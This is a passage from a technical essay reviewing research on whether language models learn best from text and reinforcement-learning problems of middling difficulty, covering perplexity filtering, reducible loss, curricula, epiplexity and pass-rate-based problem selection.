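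Nearly all of these studies rely on naturally occurring differences in curiosity, so some other property of the questions could have made people both curious and likely to remember. Taylor (2022), in *Curious About What You Know?*, cites earlier research in which experimenters manipulated curiosity directly and found no increase in learning. These manipulations may have changed curiosity too little to affect memory. But until such experiments show a benefit, the fact that people remember interesting answers better is not good evidence that making them curious would help them learn more.

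## Does a language model learn best from text of middling difficulty?

Wilson and colleagues derived their 85 per cent rule for a learner that uses gradient descent to improve at choosing between two answers. A language model in its first stage of training also improves by gradient descent, but at each position it assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible tokens. Predicting them all takes more than one skill, so the model may not have a single best error rate. Whether it learns best from text of middling difficulty depends on how the training rule treats easy and hard tokens, and on what the easiest and hardest text in the collection is like.

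### What each token contributes

The model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The training procedure then works out how the surprisal of the token that actually came next would change if each score changed slightly. The result is

error signal = predicted probability − actual outcome

where the outcome is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its signal. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the signal for that token is −0.1 and its score rises a little. If the model gave it only 0.05, the signal is −0.95 and the push is nine and a half times as strong.

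So the signal grows with difficulty. In Twomey and Westermann's network, an extra factor, o × (1 − o), weakened the signal when the output was far from the target, which produced an inverted U. Using surprisal as the measure of error cancels this factor. Later steps in training rescale the signal and sometimes cap it, but none singles out tokens of middling difficulty.

A strong signal doesn't always lead to learning, however. Suppose the text is a record of coin tosses, and consider the signal for "heads".

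| Coin and model | Signal after heads | Signal after tails | Average signal | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin; model says 50 per cent | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time; model says 50 per cent | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 1 bit |
| Same biased coin; model says 90 per cent | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 | 0.47 bits |

The average signal is the model's probability minus the true frequency. A well-calibrated predictor of a fair coin gets a signal of plus or minus one half on every toss, but the signals cancel out over many tosses, so it learns nothing. The biased coin in the second row produces the same surprisal and the same individual signals, but most of them have the same sign, so they don't fully cancel.

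Random text still uses computation, and its signals cancel only approximately. The average over 100 tosses is typically off by 0.05, which changes the model's connections for no benefit. If developers repeat the same random text many times, the model may also memorize it, which lowers its surprisal on that text but doesn't help with anything else.

Since the model can't choose its text, any preference for the middle has to come from the people who select it.

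### Cutting off both ends

Developers usually measure the difficulty of text by its perplexity, which is the exponential of a model's average surprisal per token. An average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 2³, or 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The model used to measure perplexity, called the reference model, is often separate from the model being trained.

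Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, used perplexity to decide which web text to throw away. They divided a collection of 7.6 billion tokens into passages, ranked these by perplexity, and trained models from scratch on the easiest, middle or hardest 10 to 70 per cent of the text. Most of these models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Models trained on text of middling difficulty did best, and those trained on the easiest text did worst. With a reference model of 52 billion parameters, training on the middle half lowered perplexity on new web text by 0.97 per cent compared with training on everything. Training on the middle 30 per cent lowered it by 0.80 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that language models learn best from text of middling difficulty, but the effect is small, since a 0.97 per cent fall in perplexity is a reduction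 of only about 0.014 bits per token.

Marion and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Text of middling difficulty again worked best, improving perplexity by about 1.5 per cent. But at this size, models trained on a random part of the text also did well, and sometimes beat the model trained on all of it. A random selection is no easier or harder than the whole, so differences of one or two per cent may have causes other than difficulty. The researchers also ranked passages by the average size of the error signal. The middle of that ranking again worked best, but no selection made this way beat the full collection.

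These experiments define "middle" by ranking the texts in a collection, so it depends on what else the collection contains. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), keeping high-perplexity text works better on the Pile, a public collection drawn from many sources, but keeping medium-perplexity text works better on Dolma, another collection. This may be because the hardest text in a carefully assembled collection contains less rubbish. As Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes objected, someone has to choose the end points of the scale.

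Results for program code are even less regular. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) estimates how much each training sample helps a code model on particular programming tests. On several tests, samples with low and high perplexity seem more useful than those in between. On one test, usefulness rises and then falls as perplexity increases, and on another it only rises. The paper describes perplexity as ineffective for finding useful samples because the differences are so small.

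Some developers discard the easiest and hardest text anyway. *SynthCoder* (2025) describes a code-completion model whose developers removed the 5 per cent of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5 per cent with the highest. They argued that the model had already mastered the easiest examples and that the hardest contained more errors. That is a reason to remove both extremes, but it doesn't imply that, within the remaining 90 per cent, an example at the 50th percentile teaches more than one at the 80th.

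*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the benefit comes from removing bad text. The paper filtered documents by how common their words were in the whole collection, without running any language model. On average over 20 benchmarks, this filter did better than filtering by perplexity, and it took less than a thousandth of the time. Word frequencies contain no information about what a particular model has learned so far, so the filter should not have done so well if the benefit came from matching difficulty to the learner.

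### Reducible loss

Perplexity cannot distinguish the fair coin from the biased coin that the model hasn't yet learned. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed a score that can:

reducible loss = surprisal for the model in training − surprisal for a reference model

They train the reference model on separate data of the same kind. If it too finds an example surprising, the example is probably noise. The procedure has four steps:

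1. Train a small reference model on the separate data.
2. Record its surprisal for every training example.
3. Before each update, draw more examples than needed, measure the current model's surprisal for each, and subtract the recorded value.
4. Train on the examples with the largest differences, then draw again.

A model in training might give a probability of 1/10, or a surprisal of 3.3 bits, to both a digit in a random serial number and the "9" in "3 squared is 9". The reference model also gives the serial digit a probability of 1/10, so the digit's reducible loss is 3.3 − 3.3 = 0 bits. But it gives the "9" a probability of 4/5, or a surprisal of 0.3 bits, so that token's reducible loss is 3.3 − 0.3 = 3.0 bits and the model in training should train on it. The table adds two more invented cases.

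| Next token | Surprisal for the model in training | Surprisal for the reference model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" after "in spite" | 0.03 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits |
| A digit in a random serial number | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |
| "9" after "3 squared is" | 3.3 bits | 0.3 bits | 3.0 bits |
| A technical term that the model has hardly met | 10.0 bits | 1.0 bit | 9.0 bits |

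The last token is by far the hardest and has the highest score. Examples do not score higher for being of middling difficulty, although an earlier version of the work, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), called the algorithm GoldiProx, which suggests a Goldilocks effect. A peak at intermediate surprisal would appear only if most of the very surprising examples in a collection were noise. The examples with the most left to learn would then tend to lie between the familiar and the random, and the inverted U would be a by-product, as Ten and colleagues argue it is in people.

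Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on five sets of images and two small sets of sentences. On a million photographs of clothing from the web, many with wrong labels, it reached the accuracy of ordinary training in one-eighteenth of the steps and ended 2 per cent more accurate. When they deliberately corrupted some labels, selecting the hardest examples mostly picked out the corrupted ones, which is a form of the noisy television problem.

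In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the score to single tokens. They first continued training a model of 1.1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its surprisal on individual tokens. Surprisal stayed low for 51 per cent of tokens, fell noticeably for 26 per cent, stayed high for 11 per cent and rose for 12 per cent. So most of the improvement came from about a quarter of the tokens.

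They then trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of selected mathematical text. The main model processed every page but learned only from the 60 per cent of tokens with the highest reducible loss. Its average score on mathematics benchmarks was 38.1 per cent, compared with 21.6 after ordinary training on the same pages. For a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from 70 per cent of the tokens, the average rose from 55.8 to 66.2.

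These gains are far larger than those from perplexity pruning, but skipping noise explains only part of them. The reference model's text included worked mathematics produced by other language models, so tokens typical of such text got high scores. The method therefore also steered the main model towards the kind of text it would need for the benchmarks. When Lin and colleagues used no specially selected reference text, the improvement was at most 3.3 per cent on average. Relevance to the benchmarks probably accounts for much of the larger gain.

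Rare knowledge can also get a low score, as noise does. If a fact appears in the training text but not in the reference model's text, both models will predict it poorly and its score will be close to zero. Mindermann and colleagues consider this an advantage, because unusual examples matter less for average performance. It may be a drawback for a model that people will ask about obscure subjects.

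### Easy text first

If the best level of difficulty rises as a learner improves, as Dember and Earl proposed, then the order in which a model reads text should matter, as well as which text it reads. Developers normally shuffle the text. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tests starting with easy text instead, judging difficulty by the text's length, its variety of words or how much it can be compressed.

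In three of these runs, the model did best before it reached the hardest text and then got worse. For each run, the experimenters shuffled the text the model had seen up to its best point and trained a new model on it. The new models beat a model trained on everything in random order, so leaving out the hardest text helped. But they did worse than the models that had seen the same text from easy to hard, which suggests that the order helped too. The comparison somewhat favours the ordered runs, because the experimenters chose runs that had peaked early and stopped each one at its peak.

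*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a smaller effect. It compares Pythia models, a family of open research models, trained on text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. The models passed through the same sequence of phases whatever the order. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but this difference shrank in the larger ones. Sorting by difficulty also tended to group text from the same source, so the remaining differences may have had little to do with difficulty.

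The order of training text might matter more when there is less of it. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train models on roughly as many words as a child might encounter. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), one of its two main tracks allows fewer than 10 million words and the other fewer than 100 million. A curriculum seems most likely to help here, since the organizers want to learn from how children acquire language.

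Yet *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports the results of the first challenge, mentions only one case in which a curriculum brought a significant improvement. The most consistent gains came from changes to the models and their training objectives, cleaner text and better training settings. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between performance and the amount of computation used in training, even with so little text. Because the competition entries differed in many ways at once, they can't show that ordering never helps, but a large benefit from starting with easy text should have shown up in the results.

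### Patterns of graded complexity

Real text differs in subject, style and quality as well as complexity, so experimenters have turned to artificial patterns. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The rule specifies an outcome for each of the eight combinations of states those three cells can have, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules lead to a uniform row, some produce repeating patterns, some produce patterns that look chaotic, and a few produce structures that move and collide.

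In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a separate GPT-2 model on the patterns from each of many rules. They then froze the inner layers and retrained only the input and output layers on new tasks: an easy and a hard puzzle with changing shapes, predicting chess moves, and Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps. A model that did well had presumably learned something general from the patterns.

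Models trained on more complex patterns tended to do better afterwards. The correlation between a pattern's complexity and later performance was 0.73 for the easy puzzle, 0.39 for the hard one, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim. All four are positive, so there was no peak over most of the range. Zhang and colleagues still describe a sweet spot, because models trained on certain chaotic rules, including numbers 105, 146 and 150, did worse on the hard puzzle and on chess. They call the sweet spot a "qualitative insight", and it depends on a small number of rules.

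Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chaotic patterns were too random to learn from. That explanation is doubtful for models that predicted only the next row, because the current row determines it completely. Under rule 150, for example, a cell is on in the next row if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbors are on now. A table with eight entries therefore predicts the next row perfectly, even though the pattern looks random. The researchers have better evidence that structure matters. When they shuffled the order of the rows in time, each row stayed as complex as before, but models trained on the shuffled patterns learned the easy puzzle much more slowly.

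Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested whether training on such patterns helps with actual text. Their automata had ten states per cell on a 12-by-12 grid, and a small, randomly generated neural network served as the rule. Each sequence had a new rule, which the model had to work out from the preceding grids. Models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters trained first on 164 million tokens of these patterns and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

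The patterns lowered the models' final perplexity by about 4 to 6 per cent in most comparisons. They also worked better as a first stage than ten times as many tokens of natural text. Lee and colleagues then varied the patterns' complexity, measured by how much the program gzip could compress them. A pattern that shrinks to 30 per cent of its original size is more regular than one that shrinks only to 60 per cent.

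For models that later trained on code, the best patterns were those that shrank to between 30 and 40 per cent, in the middle of the range tested. The code itself shrank to 32 per cent. For models that later trained on web text, which shrank to between 60 and 70 per cent, the best patterns were the most complex group, which shrank to no less than 50 per cent. The best complexity therefore matched what the model would need later, as the theories based on the value of information would predict. But the most complex group had no upper limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether still more chaotic patterns would have been worse for web text.

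### Structure that a limited learner can extract

Both gzip and perplexity treat random digits as highly complex. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that separates structure from noise. Imagine sending someone a large collection of data in two parts. The first is a program that assigns probabilities to the data, and the second encodes the data with the help of those probabilities. Among all programs that run within a given amount of computation, choose the one that minimizes

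total length = length of the program + expected surprisal of the data

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". The remaining expected surprisal is the random part. Coin tosses need only a short program that gives both sides equal probability, so their epiplexity is close to zero although their entropy is maximal. An endlessly repeated sentence also needs only a short program. Natural language needs a long one, because a program that predicts it well has to contain grammar, facts and much else.

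Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a neural network's training. In the simpler of their two methods, they take the surprisal of each token when the network first processes it, subtract the finished network's surprisal for the same token, and add up the differences. On a graph of surprisal during training, this total is the area between the curve and its final level. The table gives invented values for a network trained on four million tokens.

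| Text | Average surprisal in each successive million tokens | Final surprisal | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 0 |
| One sentence repeated | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.1 million bits |
| Textbooks | 6.0, 4.5, 4.0, 3.7 bits | 3.6 bits | 3.8 million bits |

This measure is closely related to learning progress, since the area is large only if surprisal keeps falling for a long time. A developer using it would look for the most epiplexity, not a middle value. But repetition and noise both have almost no epiplexity, so a graph of epiplexity against surprisal would often form an inverted U.

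The measure depends on the learner because of the limit on computation. Finzi and colleagues had language models predict the state of a cellular automaton after 48 steps instead of one. The models learned a simple rule, number 15, almost at once and made no progress on the chaotic rule 30. They improved slowly and steadily on rule 54, which had by far the most epiplexity. Rule 30 is as short as the others, and anyone who computed all 48 steps could predict the result exactly, but for a model that couldn't compute them, the result was effectively random.

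Data that is harder to predict can also be better for training. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final board placed first. When the board comes first, the model has to work out how the position could have arisen. This order left more surprisal at the end of training but had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it later solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and judged more accurately which side was ahead.

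To choose text with this measure, developers need to predict epiplexity before training on the text. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, do this by fitting a curve to the model's surprisal on each source of text:

L = ε + βn^(−α)

Here n is the number of tokens seen so far, ε is the level at which surprisal will eventually settle, and α and β describe how surprisal approaches that level. If training on one source doesn't affect surprisal on the others, the expected gain from another token is α × (L − ε). Suppose α is 0.3 for two sources. The first has a surprisal of 4.0 and will settle at 3.8, so its gain is 0.06. The second has a surprisal of 2.5 and will settle at 1.5, so its gain is 0.30. The second source is the better choice, even though it is less surprising, because its surprisal can still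 fall further.

Su and colleagues also allow for learning that carries over between sources. They tested their method on Common Pile, a collection of public-domain text, after balancing the sizes of its sources. Following progress helped a little at both model sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters, models trained with the new method averaged 43.3 per cent on ten benchmarks, compared with 42.8 for ADO, an earlier method that favours sources whose surprisal is falling fastest, and 42.2 for training without selection. At 124 million parameters, the new method and ADO were nearly equal, at 39.5 and 39.4, compared with 38.7 without selection.

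Among five sources from the Pile, those with more epiplexity also produced better models (a correlation of 0.88), but five sources is a very small sample. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports a similar relationship for artificial data, using small networks trained on sequences from various computer programs and then on text. Programs whose output had more epiplexity tended to lead to lower perplexity on the text (a correlation of −0.64), whereas the surprisal that remained at the end of training on that output did not predict that perplexity. Epiplexity separated broad types of program better than it ranked similar ones.

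Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can extract, not whether that structure will be useful. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial data sets to show the difference. The first had elaborate, regular patterns but seldom contained the cue that a later task required, while the second had simpler patterns and nearly always contained the cue. Li's score for learned structure was higher for the first set in all three runs, but the second set led to better performance on the task in two of them.

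The example supports a warning that Finzi and colleagues themselves give, but it doesn't test their measure. Li's score was essentially the lowest surprisal the model reached, so a single sentence repeated forever would have scored best. The estimate Finzi and colleagues use would give the same text almost no epiplexity.

### A sweet spot, or just more text?

The best argument for training on text of middling difficulty is that, in ordinary web text, the easiest passages repeat what the model already knows and many of the hardest are garbled. A developer who can measure only perplexity may therefore do well to keep text from the middle of the range, as Marion and colleagues found. But in a cleaner collection, or for a model that will need complex material, the hardest text available may be the best.

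The opposing view is that developers can just shuffle their text, add more of it and use more computation. The evidence supports shuffling, since ordering text from easy to hard has brought small or inconsistent gains. There is less support for selecting text at random. Su and colleagues found that a small model did better when trained only on the Pile's largest source, general web pages, than when ADO chose among all the sources by estimating what the model was ready to learn.

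Marion, Lin, Su and their colleagues trained models with at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have. Finzi and colleagues expect that learners with more computation will usually find more structure and less randomness in natural data. If they are right, a larger model may be able to learn from text that is too hard for a small reference model, and a filter tuned on small models would discard that text.

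## Do language models learn most from problems they solve about half the time?

In the first stage of training, the text supplies the right answer at every step, because it contains the next token. In the reinforcement stage, the model has to produce a right answer before a checker can reward it. This changes what a model can learn from very hard material. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.001, the error signal for that token is −0.999, close to the strongest possible, and training raises the token's score. But if the model solves a mathematics problem once in a thousand attempts, a set of eight attempts will almost always all fail, and training has no success to reinforce.

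### Learning from a group of attempts

Most experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. For each problem, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
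4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. For a problem with a pass rate of p, the chance of such a group is

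p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is under 1 per cent at a pass rate of 0.5, 43 per cent at 0.9 and 92 per cent at 0.01. The wasted attempts slow training, because generating attempts often takes longer than updating the model. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 1,000 problems from a popular training set, with 50 attempts at each. The model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 34 per cent of the problems, and the model with 7 billion failed every attempt on 26 per cent.

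### Why an even chance should help most

An even split should also teach more than a lopsided one. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, derive a limit on what a single training step can achieve. With many attempts, the group's average is close to p, so a right attempt has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one −p. The average squared advantage is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is the variance of the reward. For each attempt, there is a direction in which a change to the model's parameters would most increase that attempt's probability. Training moves the parameters along the average of these directions, after multiplying each by its attempt's advantage. For a small step, the improvement is proportional to the squared length of this average. That squared length cannot exceed the average squared advantage times S, the average squared length of the directions. So

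improvement from one step ≤ learning rate × S × p(1 − p)

This is the same expression as Atkinson's formula for motivation. It peaks at a success rate of 50 per cent, not at the 85 per cent that Wilson and colleagues derived for two-choice tasks, where guessing alone gives 50 per cent.

GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about √(p(1 − p)). This enlarges the signal from lopsided groups. With two right attempts out of eight, for example, the advantage of a right one rises from 0.75 to 1.73. Foster and colleagues write that the division removes the dependence on the pass rate. That is true of their limit, because the average squared advantage is now always 1. But Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, calculated the average update itself:

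length of the average update = √(p(1 − p)) × D

D is the distance between the average direction for right attempts and the average direction for wrong ones. Without the division, the first factor would be p(1 − p). Dividing flattens the curve but leaves its peak at p = 1/2, as long as D is similar for all problems.

| Pass rate | Groups of eight with no signal | p(1 − p), as a share of its maximum | √(p(1 − p)), as a share of its maximum |
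|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10% | 75% | 87% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 36% | 60% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 4% | 20% |

Both curves are broad, so a developer loses little by using problems with pass rates anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The curves also show only how much a model could learn from a problem. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin someone just tossed landed heads. The model is right half the time, so the question gets the highest possible score, but the model can learn nothing from it, just as a learner can learn nothing from the noisy television.

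Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, reach p(1 − p) by another route. Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Bae and colleagues calculate how far the starting model is from the best model under that penalty:

distance = ln(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β ≈ p(1 − p)/(2β²)

They present the expression on the right as a lower bound, but it is an approximation that works when the penalty is strong. Even with β = 1 and p = 0.5, the exact distance is 0.120, which is below the supposed bound of 0.125. When the penalty is weak, the peak moves towards harder problems. With β = 0.1, the distance is 0.9 at a pass rate of 0.9, 4.3 at 0.5 and 6.7 at 0.1. This makes sense because the distance measures how far training could eventually take the model, whereas the limit from Foster and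 colleagues applies only to the next step. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has more left to gain than one that solves it half the time.

### What happens when developers select for the middle

Researchers have tried several ways to find problems of medium difficulty. In LILO, the model attempts each problem in a large set eight times, then trains on the problems with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It usually keeps a quarter of the set. Bae and colleagues discard a problem's group of attempts if the pass rate falls outside a range such as 0.3 to 0.7. SPEED-RL saves time by starting with a few attempts at each problem and completing all 24 only if these include both a success and a failure. Goldilocks RL avoids those first attempts by having a second, smaller model read each question and predict how mixed the results will be.

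Two other methods reuse past results. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a problem's current pass rate from old attempts, giving more weight to those the current model would still be likely to write. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stores problems with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75 and has the model try them again some steps later.

| Method | Models | Training needed to match ordinary training | Change in final accuracy |
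|---|---|---|---|
| LILO, Foster and colleagues | Rho-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30–67% of the steps | +1.6 to +2.7 points |
| Pass-rate bands, Bae and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Under 50% of the steps with the 3B model | +2.2 to +3.8 points |
| SPEED-RL, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 16–88% of the time | Measured speed only |
| Goldilocks RL, Mahrooghi and colleagues | Five models, 1B to 7B | 22–74% of the steps | +0.3 to +4.5 points |
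| DARE, Zhou and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Fewer steps and less time | +3.9 to +6.9 points with the 1.5B model |
| Prompt Replay, Baroian and Berger | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B | Less time early on | Level, or about 2 points lower |

The training problems were almost all mathematics, ranging from the 8,000 school exercises of GSM8K to the more than 3 million problems of OpenMathReasoning. The savings were often large. On one set of about 16,000 problems, for example, SPEED-RL brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 45 per cent accuracy in 3.6 hours instead of 13.5. However, Zhang and colleagues added a note to their preprint in September 2025, warning that an issue under investigation may change the results.

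Most of these comparisons are with training on randomly chosen problems, so a method could do better just by avoiding groups with no signal, even if pass rates near a half have no special benefit. Bae and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations. Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.3 per cent on five mathematics tests after ordinary training and 27.3 per cent when they dropped only the groups with no signal. Keeping only problems with pass rates of 0.2 to 0.8, 0.3 to 0.7 or 0.4 to 0.6 gave about 30 per cent in each case, which is consistent with a broad peak in learning around a half. The narrowest range also took longer to fill because the model had to attempt and discard more problems.

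When Bae and colleagues dropped problems at only one end of the range, the average fell to between 23.8 and 25.9 per cent. One of these runs, which scored 24.9 per cent, dropped only the groups in which every attempt failed. Removing those groups should have done no harm, because they carry no signal. Differences of a point or two may therefore be due to luck or to side effects of the filtering.

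SPEED-RL provides some further evidence that models learn most from problems of intermediate difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that longer screens let in more problems with pass rates far from one half, and slowed learning. For example, a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 gets through a screen of four attempts about a third of the time, but through a screen of eight more than half the time.

Baroian and Berger raise a more serious doubt about some of these results. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did as well when they trained it on the same 32 problems at every step as when they trained it on all 13,000. They connect this with earlier work in which Qwen2.5 models improved even when the rewards were random. If the choice of problems has so little effect on these models, they are a poor test of any curriculum, and both SPEED-RL and DARE relied on them heavily.

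This doubt applies less to Goldilocks RL, because it also improved models from the OLMo and Phi families, by about 4 points each on OpenMathReasoning. Mahrooghi and colleagues used one of their eight processors for the predicting model, so their method used no more hardware than ordinary training. In four repeated runs with another model, average accuracy rose from 40.3 to 44.5 per cent, a difference several times larger than the variation between runs.

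### A predicted half can hide two extremes

A developer who wants to avoid unnecessary attempts has to predict each problem's pass rate, and the predictions can be right on average but wrong for every problem. Suppose a model always solves one kind of problem and never solves another, and the predictor cannot distinguish between them. If the two kinds are equally common, the best prediction for every problem is 0.5, but the model's attempts at any one problem will be all right or all wrong.

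Mahrooghi and colleagues express the general case as

average reward variance = μ(1 − μ) − τ²

where μ is the average pass rate of the questions that look alike to the predictor, and τ² is the variance of their true pass rates. If half of them have a pass rate of 0.1 and half 0.9, then μ is 0.5 and τ² is 0.16. The average reward variance is 0.09 instead of 0.25, and 43 per cent of groups of eight have no signal.

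Their remedy, Goldilocks RL, predicts how mixed the group will be, a measure that is low for both kinds of question. They compared it with Prompt Curriculum Learning, an earlier method that predicts the pass rate and aims for 0.5. On OpenMathReasoning, Prompt Curriculum Learning did worse than ordinary training with four of the five models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the average reward closer to 0.5 than Goldilocks RL did but produced many more groups with no signal.

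Predictions also go out of date as the model learns. Zhou and colleagues compared several existing predictors with pass rates measured from eight new attempts. Chance alone makes two such measurements of the same problem differ by about 0.17, but the predictors were off by more than 0.25, and their errors grew after about 40 training steps. Bae and colleagues also got worse results when they measured difficulty only once. With the same band of 0.2 to 0.8, their model averaged 29.8 per cent when they measured pass rates throughout training. When they used only the starting model's pass rates, it averaged 26.3 per cent, no better than with no filter.

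### When the checker makes mistakes

An answer checker can also distort the pass rate. Tests for a computer program may miss a bug, and a program that compares answers may reject a correct one in an unusual format. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast a model learns under such errors. With s for the true pass rate and q for the share of attempts that the checker accepts, their result is

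speed ∝ J × s²(1 − s)² / √(q(1 − q))

J is 1 minus the share of right answers that the checker rejects, minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With a perfect checker, J is 1, the measured pass rate q equals the true pass rate s, and learning is fastest at a pass rate of 0.5. If the checker accepts a fifth of wrong answers, learning is fastest at a true pass rate of 0.53, which the developer would measure as 0.62. A developer who kept choosing problems with a measured pass rate of 0.5 would get problems with a true rate of 0.375. By the formula, the model would still learn at 86 per cent of the best speed, so the shift itself is a small problem.

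Problems that the model never solves are a bigger concern. Because this checker accepts a fifth of wrong answers, these problems appear to have a pass rate of 0.2, and 83 per cent of groups of eight answers contain both passes and failures. A filter that removes only groups with no such mix would keep most of them, and training would reinforce the wrong answers that happened to pass. Keeping only groups with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 would reject more of these groups.

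In Rad and colleagues' theory, checking errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J is above zero. If J falls below zero, the model gets worse. They found the same turning point when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and deliberately added checking errors.

### Faster learning or better models?

A student who always takes the largest immediate gain can end up with a lower total, as in the earlier example of history and chemistry. A model might likewise improve quickly on problems it solves about half the time and then stop improving. Prompt Replay's models gained accuracy faster at first, but ordinary training caught up, and in two of the three experiments it levelled off about 2 points higher when Baroian and Berger let it run longer. They suspect that they reused problems too often, up to 15 times each, so the model overfitted to a small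 set.

Training only on problems of middling difficulty could do lasting harm, because the model could forget how to solve easy problems and would never get the chance to learn to solve hard ones. For this reason, Prompt Replay fills at least a quarter of each batch with fresh problems of any difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues found that choosing problems with a predicted pass rate of 0.5 sped up training but raised final accuracy only slightly. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 67.4 per cent of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after ordinary training, and 67.9 to 69.8 per cent after training on selected problems. With the most accurate predictor of pass rates, the model solved 69.8 per cent overall, but its accuracy on the hardest of the five levels fell from 45.5 to 43.3 per cent.

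Selection can also fail to help a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning. Foster and colleagues tried LILO on one such model and found plenty of problems that it solved only some of the time, but its accuracy barely rose. In their other experiments, training accuracy on GSM8K approached 95 per cent while accuracy on new problems stayed below 60 per cent, and selection did not narrow this gap.

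The best evidence that the advantage lasts comes from the longest runs. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained for between 13,400 and 40,000 steps on OpenMathReasoning, and their method was still 2.7 to 4.3 points ahead at the end. With more than 3 million problems to choose from, the model seldom trained on the same one twice, which may be why it avoided Prompt Replay's problem. But even 40,000 steps don't show that ordinary training would never catch up, and none of the models in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters.

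### The case for the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* which problems a developer should buy if the budget covers only a tenth of them. They had each model attempt every GSM8K problem five times, ranked the problems by pass rate, and trained separate copies of the model on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth near the median and a random tenth. The table gives the gains in accuracy on new problems, in percentage points.

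| Model | Easiest | Near the median | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems gave the best results with every model, and a random tenth did at least as well as the problems near the median. Pikus and colleagues got a similar ranking on puzzles about tracking objects as they change places, though a tenth of that training set was only about a dozen puzzles. They also report that the model trained on the hardest problems did best on a much harder competition, but its lead over the untrained model was one problem out of 15.

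In a sample of 1,000 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B solved 409 less than a quarter of the time, so the hardest tenth must have been problems that it solved at most once in five attempts. These figures suggest that the hardest problems were not merely of middling difficulty for this model, as they might be for one that found GSM8K easy. Still, five attempts are too few to show that a problem is impossible, because a model with a pass rate of 0.2 fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

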